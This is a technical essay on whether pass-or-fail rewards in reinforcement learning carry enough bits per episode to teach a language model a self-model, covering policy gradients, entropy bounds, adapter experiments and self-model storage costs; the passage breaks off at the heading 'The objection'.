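# Sparse outcome rewards and self-models: can a few bits per episode teach a language model about itself?

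## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and why it might favour a self-model

A language model is a computer program that predicts and writes text. Developers train it by making many small, automatic corrections to the numbers inside the program. In recent years, a growing part of that training has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some researchers expect this to give a model a self-model, meaning information inside the model about its own abilities, tendencies, states or situation that it can use or report. A model with a good self-model could estimate how likely it is to solve a problem before starting on it. Whether a score alone can teach something this detailed depends on how the training works and how much information the score contains.

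### The stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

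Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. It goes through existing text and, at each position, adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same rule to chosen example answers, so that the model learns to answer questions as an assistant would. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of these stages for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives its figures for the 32-billion-weight version that reasons at length before it answers.

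| Stage | Amount | Source of the text | What the update makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 5.5 trillion tokens, then two shorter runs on 100 billion each | mainly web pages, academic papers and code | the token that came next |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.25 million examples | mostly answers from other models | the next token of the example answer |
| Preference optimisation | 200,000 pairs | a strong and a weak model from Alibaba's Qwen family | the better answer, relative to the worse |
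| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts; 750 updates, later extended to 2,300 | the model itself | attempts that score above average |

The third column shows that, until the last stage, the model trains almost entirely on text that something else produced. Only the last stage, reinforcement learning, is on-policy, meaning that it uses outputs that the current model produced.

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model facts about itself directly. The Olmo data include 290 "identity prompts", and the team filtered out answers in which a model identified itself as another developer's. Preference optimisation relied on the contrast between stronger and weaker answers. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their fine-tuned model to imitate more answers from a strong Qwen model, its performance fell, but it improved when they trained it to prefer the same kind of answers over those of a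 much weaker Qwen model.

Developers can also skip stages. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on example answers.

### One problem, sixteen attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* prints one of the problems on which an intermediate version of R1-Zero worked. For a number $a$ greater than 1, the model has to find the sum of the real solutions of

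$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x.$$

(There is one real solution, so the sum is $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$.) During training, the model attempts such a problem 16 times. Each attempt, from prompt to final answer, is called an episode, or rollout. The attempts differ because the model draws its tokens at random. In the printed attempt, the model squares both sides, gets a fourth-degree equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait" and goes back to the beginning. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to twice that late in training.

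A program then compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, a single score at the end of an episode. (R1-Zero also earned a reward, unrelated to the mathematics, for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers.) Outcome rewards can also take values between 0 and 1. For open-ended chat, Ettinger and colleagues had a second language model grade each response on that scale.

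Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer, so the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is +0.75 for each of the four right attempts and −0.25 for each of the twelve wrong ones. The update then makes every token of a right attempt somewhat more likely, given the tokens before it, and every token of a wrong attempt somewhat less likely. Each right attempt has three times as much weight in the update as each wrong one.

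All tokens in an attempt get the same advantage. If a right attempt contains a false start, the false start also gets +0.75. If a wrong attempt was flawless until a slip in the last line, its good steps are penalised as much as the slip. The procedure cannot separate good steps from bad ones within a single attempt. It works because good steps appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, so the misplaced credit tends to cancel over many attempts.

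When all 16 attempts at a problem get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Ettinger and colleagues drop these groups of attempts and draw new problems until the batch is full.

DeepSeek's version of the calculation then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. In the example, this turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. The division matters more on hard problems. With one success in 16 attempts, it raises the successful attempt's advantage from 0.94 to 3.87. The Olmo team left the division out because it inflates the weight of problems on which the model nearly always or nearly never succeeds. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out a drawback of leaving it out, which is that a lone success on a hard problem may be the example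 most worth learning from.

### The policy gradient

The rule behind these updates is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model as a chooser of actions, which here are tokens). With one advantage for the whole attempt it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward a model with those weights earns. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the model's attempts, and $A$ is the advantage of an attempt. The prompt is $x$, the attempt has $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. The probability the model gave that token at that point is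 $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$.

For each token of an attempt, the training algorithm computes the change to the weights that would make that token more likely. It adds up these changes, multiplies the sum by the attempt's advantage, averages the results over the attempts, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. The formula uses a logarithm because the probability of a whole attempt is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per token.

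Subtracting the average reward makes the update less noisy without biasing it. A model's probabilities always add up to one, so shifting the reward for every possible output by the same amount doesn't change the average update. Strictly, this holds when the average is taken over the *other* attempts. Including the attempt itself, as the group average does, shrinks the update by a constant factor (15/16 for a group of 16), as Lambert shows for the version without the division.

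When the only reward arrives at the end, treating every token as a separate action with its own score gets no more information from that reward, as Jang (2026) explains in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*. Each token's score would be the sum of the rewards still to come. That sum is the same final 0 or 1 at every position, so the update is the same as when the whole answer is scored. Jang says laboratories score whole answers because they have no good way to score single tokens, and because some results, such as whether code passes its tests, cannot be known until the code is complete.

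Longer attempts also make the estimate noisier. The terms for different tokens can vary together, and an attempt of $T$ tokens has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of terms, so in the worst case the variance of the update grows with the square of the length. Olmo's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and an attempt of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs.

Working systems add safeguards to the formula that clip updates that would change a token's probability too far at once, and some also penalise the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. These terms depend only on probabilities that the models compute, so they add no information about the task. The training is also only approximately on-policy. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek collected 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the weights had been updated 15 times since the model wrote the text.

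This crude method can still improve a skill a great deal. R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, with rewards only for correct answers and correct format.

### Entropy

To say how little a score tells, one needs a unit. A bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. For other cases the measure is entropy, the average information gained by learning an outcome:

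$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Now take a coin loaded to land heads nine times in ten. Heads was to be expected, and learning of it yields only 0.15 bits. Tails yields 3.32 bits, but it comes up one time in ten, and the weighted average is 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, since the result tells an observer nothing that was not certain beforehand.

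A pass-or-fail reward has only two outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. Its entropy depends on the pass rate, the probability that the model succeeds at the task. The same formula gives the entropy of the model's choice of next token. For example, if four tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible, the entropy is 2 bits. Some papers, including *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), use natural logarithms and so measure entropy in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

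### Why on-policy training might reward a self-model

In pretraining, the model's predictions have no effect on the text that follows, so Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that the model has no incentive to represent the consequences of its own outputs or to recognise its own writing. In reinforcement learning, each token the model generates becomes part of its input for later tokens, and the score depends on where they lead. Information about its own behaviour could then help it score higher. For example, if a model often loses a sign when it squares an equation, and its weights encode this tendency, it can check that line for the error. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, had already made a related prediction based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that perception and action both serve to reduce prediction errors. They compare the model to a person whose only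 sensory input is the feeds from dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help this person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand is a highly effective way to do it.

The argument shows an incentive to form a self-model, but not that training acts on that incentive. It also fits reinforcement learning less well than it first appears. Kulveit and colleagues had in mind a loop in which a model's behaviour after release affects its later training, and they counted a training environment where actions influence the reward as only a minimal version of it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation on other models' text are enough to make a model respond differently to its own writing, so at least this part of a self-model does not need on-policy training.

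The objection to this idea starts from the advantage, the other factor in the formula. The model wrote nearly everything in the episode except the prompt, so the reward is almost the only new information it receives. That reward is often only a single "right" or "wrong" after more than ten thousand tokens.

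## How many bits one episode's reward can carry

A pass-or-fail reward works like the loaded coin. At a pass rate of $p$, a pass carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a fail $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits, and the average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This entropy reaches its maximum of one bit at $p=0.5$. It depends only on how often each result occurs, not on the scores the checker assigns. For example, *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on keeping rare correct solutions from dropping out of training, lets a wrong answer score either 0 or −1, and the entropy is the same in both cases.

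### Rewards and labels

In supervised training, each example includes the right answer, called the label. If the model gave that answer probability $p$, the label carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. As $p$ gets smaller, the label carries more bits and the reward carries fewer.

| Pass rate $p$ | Bits in the reward, on average | Bits in the label | Label divided by reward | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
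|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 7 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 82 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9.97 | 870 | 98% |

The gap exists because a fail rules out only the answer that was tried. If a problem has a thousand equally plausible answers, a fail leaves 999 of them, while the label leaves one.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the label carries on average at least as many bits as the reward. Above a pass rate of one half, the formulas seem to give the reward more bits because they compare its average with a single case for the label. At $p=0.9$ the reward carries an average of 0.47 bits, while the label carries only 0.15 bits when it confirms the answer the model already favoured. But the label contradicts that answer one time in ten, and then it carries at least 3.32 bits. Averaged over both cases, the label carries at least 0.47 bits.

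A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tests the comparison on a toy problem where a small network memorises one number between 1 and $N$. Supervised training took 2 episodes at every size. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward took 19 episodes for $N=10$, 129 for $N=100$ and 599 for $N=500$. The post attributes the gap to a label carrying $\log_2 N$ bits and a reward carrying one, which predicts a ratio of 6.6 for $N=100$, but the measured ratio was about 65. The entropy formula is much closer. A network guessing among 100 numbers has a pass rate of 0.01, for which the table gives a ratio of 82. The formula gives about 7 for $N=10$ and 430 for $N=500$, and the experiment gave 9.5 and 300.

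The agreement is decent for a calculation that ignores how the pass rate changes during learning. But the toy problem is almost a direct implementation of the formula, so it offers little evidence about language models. The post's attempt to repeat the experiment with a language model failed, with only 3 of 120 runs learning the task.

### Rare successes

Real training procedures extract less than $H(p)$, because a group whose attempts all fail produces no update. If the 16 attempts in a group are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^{16}$, which is about 85% at a pass rate of $p=0.01$. Training then takes nearly seven groups on average, or about 108 attempts, to get one that produces an update. Sixteen failures at this pass rate do carry 0.23 bits of information in total, but the procedure discards it. At a pass rate of 0.99, about 85% of groups also produce no update, because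 every attempt passes.

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit on average, but a single rare pass can carry much more. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a pass carries $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits, while each fail carries about 0.0000014 bits. The average is about 0.00002 bits per attempt. Over a million attempts, the rewards carry about 21 bits, of which 20 come from the one pass and the rest from all the fails together. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model writes ten billion tokens for those 21 bits.

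The label would also have carried twenty bits. After a pass, the training procedure has an answer and confirmation that it is right, which is what a label supplies. Developers therefore cannot get around the limit by using the model's passing answers for supervised fine-tuning. Each such example takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the information per attempt is as low as before.

The policy gradient also gives no extra weight to a surprising pass. A lone pass in a group of 16 gets the same advantage whether the pass rate was one in a hundred or one in a million. An ideal learner could get about 20 bits from the one-in-a-million pass, but the actual update may get much less.

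### A bound for the whole run

The same reasoning extends from one reward to a full training run. Let $F$ be the unknown task, meaning the rule the checker uses to score an attempt (for mathematics problems, the answer key). Let $W_0$ be the starting weights, $X$ the prompts, $Z$ the sampling noise (all the random numbers the model uses to draw its tokens), $R_1,\dots,R_n$ the rewards and $W_n$ the final weights.

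Someone who had $W_0$, $X$, $Z$ and the list of rewards could replay the whole run without ever seeing the task. The starting weights, the first prompts and the first random numbers determine the first attempts. The first rewards then determine the first update, which gives the weights that write the next attempts, and so on up to $W_n$. Anything the final weights contain about the task must therefore have come in through the rewards:

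$$I(F;W_n\mid W_0,X,Z)\;\le\;H(R_1,\dots,R_n\mid W_0,X,Z)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(R_i\mid W_0,X)\;\le\;n.$$

The quantity on the left is the mutual information between the task and the final weights. It measures how many bits about the task someone would learn from the final weights if they already had the starting weights, the prompts and the sampling noise. The first step uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation can add information about something beyond what its inputs contain. The second step holds because several results together never carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone. The last step requires every reward to be pass or fail.

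An attempt's term in the sum is $H(p)$ if its pass rate $p$ is known in advance. Otherwise, the reward also gives information about $p$, so the term can be somewhat larger, but never more than one bit.

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, 2025) derives the limit for a single update. In the policy gradient, the advantage multiplies a direction of change that has one number for each weight, often billions of them. That direction depends only on the model and the text it has just written, so the advantage is the only part that depends on the unknown reward rule. The update therefore cannot carry more information about that rule than the entropy of the advantage, however large the model is.

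A group of 16 attempts carries at most 16 bits in total, because the procedure computes all 16 advantages from the same 16 passes and fails. This limit holds even though each attempt's advantage can take 31 values, which could encode almost 5 bits on its own.

For problems with a single right answer, even 16 bits is far too generous. Suppose that 16 attempts end in five different answers. Then either one of the five is right or none is, which makes six possibilities and at most $\log_2 6$, or 2.6 bits, for the entire group. If all 16 answers differ, the limit is $\log_2 17$, or 4.1 bits. Repeated attempts at one problem mostly ask the checker the same question again. (This tighter limit does not apply to tasks such as programming, where many different answers can pass.)

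### What the bound assumes

The main assumption is that only the rewards bring in outside information during training. The sum leaves out any information from error messages from programs the model runs, web pages it retrieves, replies from users or text from a stronger model. R1-Zero's second reward, for correct format, needs its own terms in the sum. Strictly speaking, the developers' choices also add information. If they run the training eight times and keep the version that does best on a test, that choice adds at most 3 bits.

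The limit also depends on the learning method. Thinking Machines notes that the limit of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients, since an algorithm that trains the model to predict its observations could learn much more from the same episode. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats what information an agent should seek and retain as a central question in designing agents that learn from little data.

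The bound is conditional on the starting weights, so it does not count anything they already contain. One bit is enough to choose between two behaviours that would each take millions of bits to write down, provided that the model can already do both. The bound limits how many such choices the rewards can settle, but not how complicated the chosen behaviour is.

A run can also fall far short of the limit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies training with random rewards, which follows the usual procedure except that the reward no longer depends on whether the response is correct. A reward decided by a fair coin has one full bit of entropy but carries no information about the task. Checkers that sometimes mark right answers wrong are a milder case, because some of the reward's entropy comes from their errors.

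### Earlier versions of the argument

Well before large language models, Geoffrey Hinton argued that a single score provides little information for learning. *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (Hinton, 2005) asks whether people owe their vision mainly to evolution or to what they see during their lives. Hinton wrote that evolution "suffers from an information bottleneck because fitness is a scalar", meaning a single number. He bet that evolution's main contribution was a learning algorithm that could use gradients with very many components, which he said could provide millions of bits per second.

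A year later, Hinton (2006) applied similar reasoning to labels in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*. He pointed out that an image's label carries at most the logarithm of the number of classes. With ten classes of handwritten digits, the limit is 3.3 bits for an image of 784 pixels. Large networks would therefore need very many labelled images, so he proposed having them learn the structure of the images first and the labels afterwards. Language models follow the same order, with pretraining first.

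Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made the comparison famous with a picture of a cake. In his January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), reinforcement learning was the cherry, with "a few bits for some samples". Supervised learning was the icing, with 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and unsupervised prediction was the cake, with millions of bits, which he called unreliable. The slides also quote Hinton's 2014 remark that the brain has about $10^{14}$ connections but only about $10^9$ seconds to learn in, so only perception could supply enough constraints. According to LeCun, Hinton had been saying this since the late 1970s. LeCun's 2019 slides give the same figures for reinforcement learning and supervised learning.

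Researchers at DeepMind responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, according to Synced (2019), to show that reinforcement learning can draw on many reward signals. That is a fair point, since LeCun's figures assumed only occasional rewards. The usual training of reasoning models fits that assumption quite well.

### Bits per token

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025) applies the limit to language models. It compares how much information each kind of training supplies per token the model processes.

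For pretraining, Ord started with the vocabulary size. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, or about 11 if the token frequencies are known. A model that has already learned a lot can predict most tokens fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord put the remaining information at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. Thinking Machines uses about 1 bit, but the difference hardly matters for what follows.

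For reinforcement learning, Ord took attempts of more than 10,000 tokens as typical of the first reasoning models. One pass-or-fail reward per attempt then gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. The rate is even lower for agents, which use tools and work through many steps on long tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had a budget of about 16 million tokens per task in one set of software tests, and Ord guessed that it might write about a million of them, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. Compared with 3 bits per token, the reward supplies at least 30,000 times less information per token for the reasoning models and at least 3 million times less for the long agent tasks. The gap also grows within a single training run. R1-Zero's attempts lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, so the maximum information per token fell by a factor of 18.

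Ord checked his pretraining figure against the size of GPT-4, which he took to have about $10^{12}$ weights and about $10^{13}$ tokens of training text. At roughly 30 bits of storage per weight, this gives 3 bits of capacity per token, which matches his estimate. The match is weaker support than it appears, because experiments that Thinking Machines cites found that networks can store only about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could hold only about 0.2 bits per training token, but this is still 2,000 times the reward's limit of 0.0001 bits per token.

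Ord cautioned that his figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn far less from either kind of training. He also noted that scores for partial success could raise the ceiling for rewards, and that one bit per episode is the best case, which requires a pass rate of 50%. He added that bits differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment matters to almost no one. Because reinforcement learning has plainly worked, Ord guessed that the shortage of bits limits breadth, with models improving a lot at the tasks they train on and little elsewhere.

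The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that long attempts are only half of the problem. The information gained per unit of computing is the number of samples per unit of computing multiplied by the bits per sample, and the bits per sample depend on the pass rate. Patel argues for plotting the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold increase the same width. On his reading of the scaling laws (the regular relations between computing and performance), going from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The reward seems to carry at least as many bits as the label only when the pass rate is one half or higher. That range fills half of a graph with evenly spaced pass rates, which Patel considers misleading, but only 6% of a logarithmic graph covering the five tenfold steps from 1 in 100,000 to 1.

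This would be a strong argument against training a language model from scratch on rewards alone, but it is weaker when applied to a pretrained model. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, and pass rates on particular tasks need not follow them. Developers also don't start reinforcement learning with pass rates near zero. If R1-Zero's pass rate on every training problem had equaled its AIME accuracy, the reward would have carried 0.62 bits per attempt at the start of training (15.6% accuracy) and 0.76 at the end (77.9%). The true figures would be lower, because an average of 50% can include problems the model always solves and problems it never solves, and the rewards on those carry no information. Patel also says that pretraining raises the pass rate to where rewards are informative, and that well-ordered problems or play against an opponent of nearly equal strength can keep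 it there.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog essay, accepts the count of bits but notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains after as few as ten updates. It argues that nearly all the information in pretraining is about which token comes next, and most of it is irrelevant to any given task, while the reward's single bit is about success at that task. A few bits can therefore improve the model substantially when the change it needs is small, though the essay agrees that they could never teach a model language from nothing.

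The essay argues that the number of bits per token cannot be what matters, because supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts corrects the model at every token and yet, according to the essay, does less well than policy gradients. This is surprising only if those tokens count as new information. The model wrote them, so by the replay argument above, the only information added from outside is that the attempt passed. Fine-tuning on passes alone also ignores the fails, so there is little reason to expect it to outperform policy gradients. The observation is consistent with the bound.

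*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) counts bits differently, assigning them to individual tokens. At any point in an attempt, the model has some probability of ending with the right answer, and the number of bits it still needs is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A token that raises the probability from 1/8 to 1/4 contributes one bit. The paper shows that policy gradients can, on average, credit tokens for this progress even when the only reward comes at the end.

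Crediting bits to each token divides the information in a pass among the tokens that led to it. This doesn't get around the limit, because the bits credited in a successful attempt always add up to $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the pass rate at the start. For a problem with a pass rate of 1/16, the total is 4 bits, whether the solution takes ten tokens or ten thousand. The training procedure also can't observe the probability of passing after each token, so it has to estimate these probabilities from the final rewards of many attempts.

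### Training with very small adapters

If rewards bring in so little, a model should need few adjustable weights to take it all in. Thinking Machines tested this with adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W'=W+\gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, sets the size of the adapter. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 adapter for it has one column and one row, 8,192 numbers in all.

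The team varied the rank from 1 to 512 and compared each adapter with training all of the weights. They tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each update, for every setting so that a poor choice would not skew the comparison. In supervised fine-tuning on instructions and worked reasoning, the high-rank adapters kept pace with full training. The low-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, and those with smaller ranks fell behind sooner. The team interprets this as the adapters running out of capacity.

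The reinforcement learning experiments rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. For the main runs, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, on GSM (school arithmetic) and MATH (harder problems). They avoided Alibaba's Qwen models because Qwen's pretraining had included material to improve its mathematics, which would have made it harder to see what reinforcement learning added. A rank-1 adapter reached the same best accuracy as full training, within the noise in the results.

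A larger experiment used a Qwen model on a bigger and harder set of problems, with attempts of up to 8,192 tokens. The model improved at nearly the same rate with adapters of different ranks as with full training, and the resulting models scored similarly to each other on AIME problems that were not in the training set. The model began to backtrack and check its work with both methods.

Schulman and colleagues had expected this from counting bits. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so at one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million weights, almost ten times the number of bits. (By the same reasoning, they predict that an adapter could reproduce R1-Zero, whose run had 5.3 million episodes.) The true amount was probably much smaller. If each problem has one right answer, the rewards for a group of 32 attempts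 carry at most $\log_2 33$, or about 5 bits, for a total of about 50,000 bits over the run.

This result is expected from the bound, but it is a weak test of it. At 2 bits per weight, the rank-1 adapter could store about 6 million bits, nearly 19 times the estimate for the run. Even if each attempt had taught the model ten bits, the total of 3.2 million would still have fit. The experiment can rule out that the model needed to store vastly more than the estimate, but it can't distinguish one bit per attempt from ten.

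Another possible explanation for the same result is that the model needed only a small change to do better at mathematics, because pretraining had already taught it most of what it needed. A small adapter would then be enough however much information the rewards carried. Later experiments that trained as few as 13 weights also suggest this. The supervised runs help a little to separate the two explanations, because the small adapters did run out of capacity when the text came from outside the model and every token carried something new. But those runs also used different data and trained the model to imitate much more than correct answers.

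A failure would have been just as hard to interpret. If the rank-1 adapter had lagged behind, the cause might have been that small adapters are awkward to train, which would not have weakened the bound. The bound follows from the replay argument, which needs no experiment as long as its assumptions hold. The adapter results add the practical finding that, on these mathematics tasks, everything useful that reinforcement learning taught the model fitted into about 3 million weights, less than 1/2000 of the number in the original model.

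## What a self-model has to store, and the objection stated premise by premise

The rewards in Thinking Machines' MATH run carried at most 320,000 bits, and those in R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes carried at most 5.3 million bits. If every R1-Zero problem had a single right answer, each group of 16 attempts could carry at most 4.1 bits, which would lower R1-Zero's total to about 1.4 million. Whether this many bits is too few depends on what the self-model has to contain. A model could store a few facts about itself in less space than a line of text, but it could not fit a full copy of its own weights inside itself.

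The blog post *Self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal* divides the subject into self-knowledge (how much a model knows about the system with its name), self-location (whether it can tell that it is that system) and introspection (whether it knows any of this directly or infers all of it). Because the objection is about bits, this section instead divides the subject by how many bits each part requires. The figures that follow are illustrations based on round numbers, not measurements.

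### Four kinds of self-model

General facts take the fewest bits. Picking one developer out of 1,000 takes 10 bits, picking the month in which the training text ends out of 128 months takes 7, and each yes-or-no fact, such as whether the model can see images, takes one. About 30 bits therefore cover the developer, the month and a dozen or so yes-or-no facts. Self-location takes a similar number of bits. If the pretraining text describes 1,000 AI systems, 10 bits identify which one the model is, and everything it has read about that system then becomes information about itself. Models often have such facts already. Kale and Dhami (2025) developed *KnowRL*, a method for training models to judge which tasks they can do. They filtered out tasks that mention images or video, partly because the models' awareness of being text-only was high before the training began.

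A more useful self-model would store the model's success rate on each type of task. Suppose there are 1,000 types, such as long division or translating contracts, and the self-model records each rate as one of eight levels, each 12.5 percentage points wide. Each rate takes 3 bits, so the whole table takes 3,000 bits.

The table needs fewer bits if the model already knows what is hard for AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured the behaviour of several models in nine evaluations and estimated how much of the variation between situations is specific to each model. For success on different academic subjects, the share was about 4%, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. With only 4% of the variance left, the spread is a fifth of the original, so each value takes $\log_2 5$, or 2.3, fewer bits to locate. The 3,000 bits would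 shrink to about 700. For some tests of whether a tool-using agent breaks its operator's policy, the share was about 97%, so general knowledge of AI systems would save almost no bits. Both estimates depend on which models are compared.

The next step up is to predict the outcome on each item, for instance whether the model will get a given question right. At one bit per item, a list for 10 million items takes 10 million bits. The blog post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* suggests that introspecting might be more efficient than memorising every question the model can or can't answer. Instead of storing the list, the model could apply one rule to its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) for all 10 million items.

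Such a rule can be small. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results, to predict a model's success rate on a problem before it writes anything. A probe that reads 4,000 activations needs 4,000 numbers, or 8,000 bits at two bits each. On problems from a school mathematics competition, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.64 with the measured success rates, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A predictor that used only the words of the problem reached 0.25 to 0.47. So the activations contain some information about the model's chances beyond the wording of the question, but far from everything. Researchers attach the probe from outside, so its success doesn't show that the model uses this information.

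A self-model that fully simulates the model needs the most storage. A copy of 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits. At the measured capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, the model could hold only about 16 billion bits, even if it held nothing else.

A simulation may not need a literal copy. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, start from quines, which are programs that print their own source code without reading it from a file. A quine carries a description of itself and uses it twice, once as instructions and once as text to reproduce. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, extends the trick to programs that do other things with their own code, and Zhang and colleagues use it to construct a program that simulates itself. They say that the description "need not be a literal,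 uncompressed copy of every weight". The construction shows that such programs can exist. It doesn't show that a language model contains one, and Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have complete introspection in this sense. (A model can also find out what it would answer by answering, which needs no extra storage but comes too late for a prediction.)

| Self-model | Illustration | Bits to store | Episodes to learn it from passes and fails alone |
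|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | developer, training date, some yes-or-no facts | about 30 | most of them leave no trace in the rewards |
| Reliability by type of task | 1,000 types at eight levels | 3,000 | about 100,000 |
| Outcome on each item, as a list | 10 million items | 10 million | at least 10 million |
| Full simulation, as a copy | 8 billion 16-bit weights | 128 billion | at least 128 billion |

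### Storing a fact and learning it

The 3,000 bits for reliability and the 100,000 episodes it takes to learn them differ by a factor of 33. The reason is that passes and fails are a noisy way to measure a rate. If the true pass rate is $p$, the rate observed in $n$ attempts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p=0.5$ and $n=100$, the standard error is five percentage points, so the observed rate falls within five points of the true rate about two times in three. Getting that close 95% of the time would take about 385 attempts. At 100 attempts per type, 1,000 types take 100,000 episodes.

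Most of the information in those attempts is about something other than the rate. If every pass rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, 100 results carry about 75 bits on average. The part that concerns the rate is roughly

$$I\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n-0.6,$$

or 2.7 bits for $n=100$. The other 72 bits record which particular attempts passed. Because of the logarithm, quadrupling the number of attempts adds only one bit about the rate, which is what it takes to halve the error.

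The gap is even wider for a very reliable model. One bit can record whether the model fails once in 100 attempts or once in 1,000, but telling these rates apart takes around 500 episodes, in which one would expect five failures at the first rate and half a failure at the second. Episodes also take longer when the tasks are long. Toby Ord's essay for Oxford AIGI quotes Steve Newman's remark that when tasks are month-long projects, learning one bit per month is a slow way to make progress. Measuring a success rate on such projects to within five percentage points would take a hundred of them.

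Researchers who measure models also need many attempts per question. Lugoloobi and colleagues had the smaller models attempt each of 4,000 competition problems 50 times, or about 200,000 attempts per model. With the larger GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they could manage only five attempts per question, which leaves a standard error of up to 22 percentage points in each estimated success rate. A trained probe can estimate the success rate without any attempts, but training it requires measured success rates.

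A readout also has limits that more data won't remove. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort went from low to high, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40, while the problems' difficulty for human students could be predicted about as well as before. Noise in the five-attempt estimates may explain part of the fall, since it matters more when a model gets nearly everything right. But the outcome of a longer attempt also depends more on tokens the model has not yet sampled, which no probe could read from the prompt.

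### The objection

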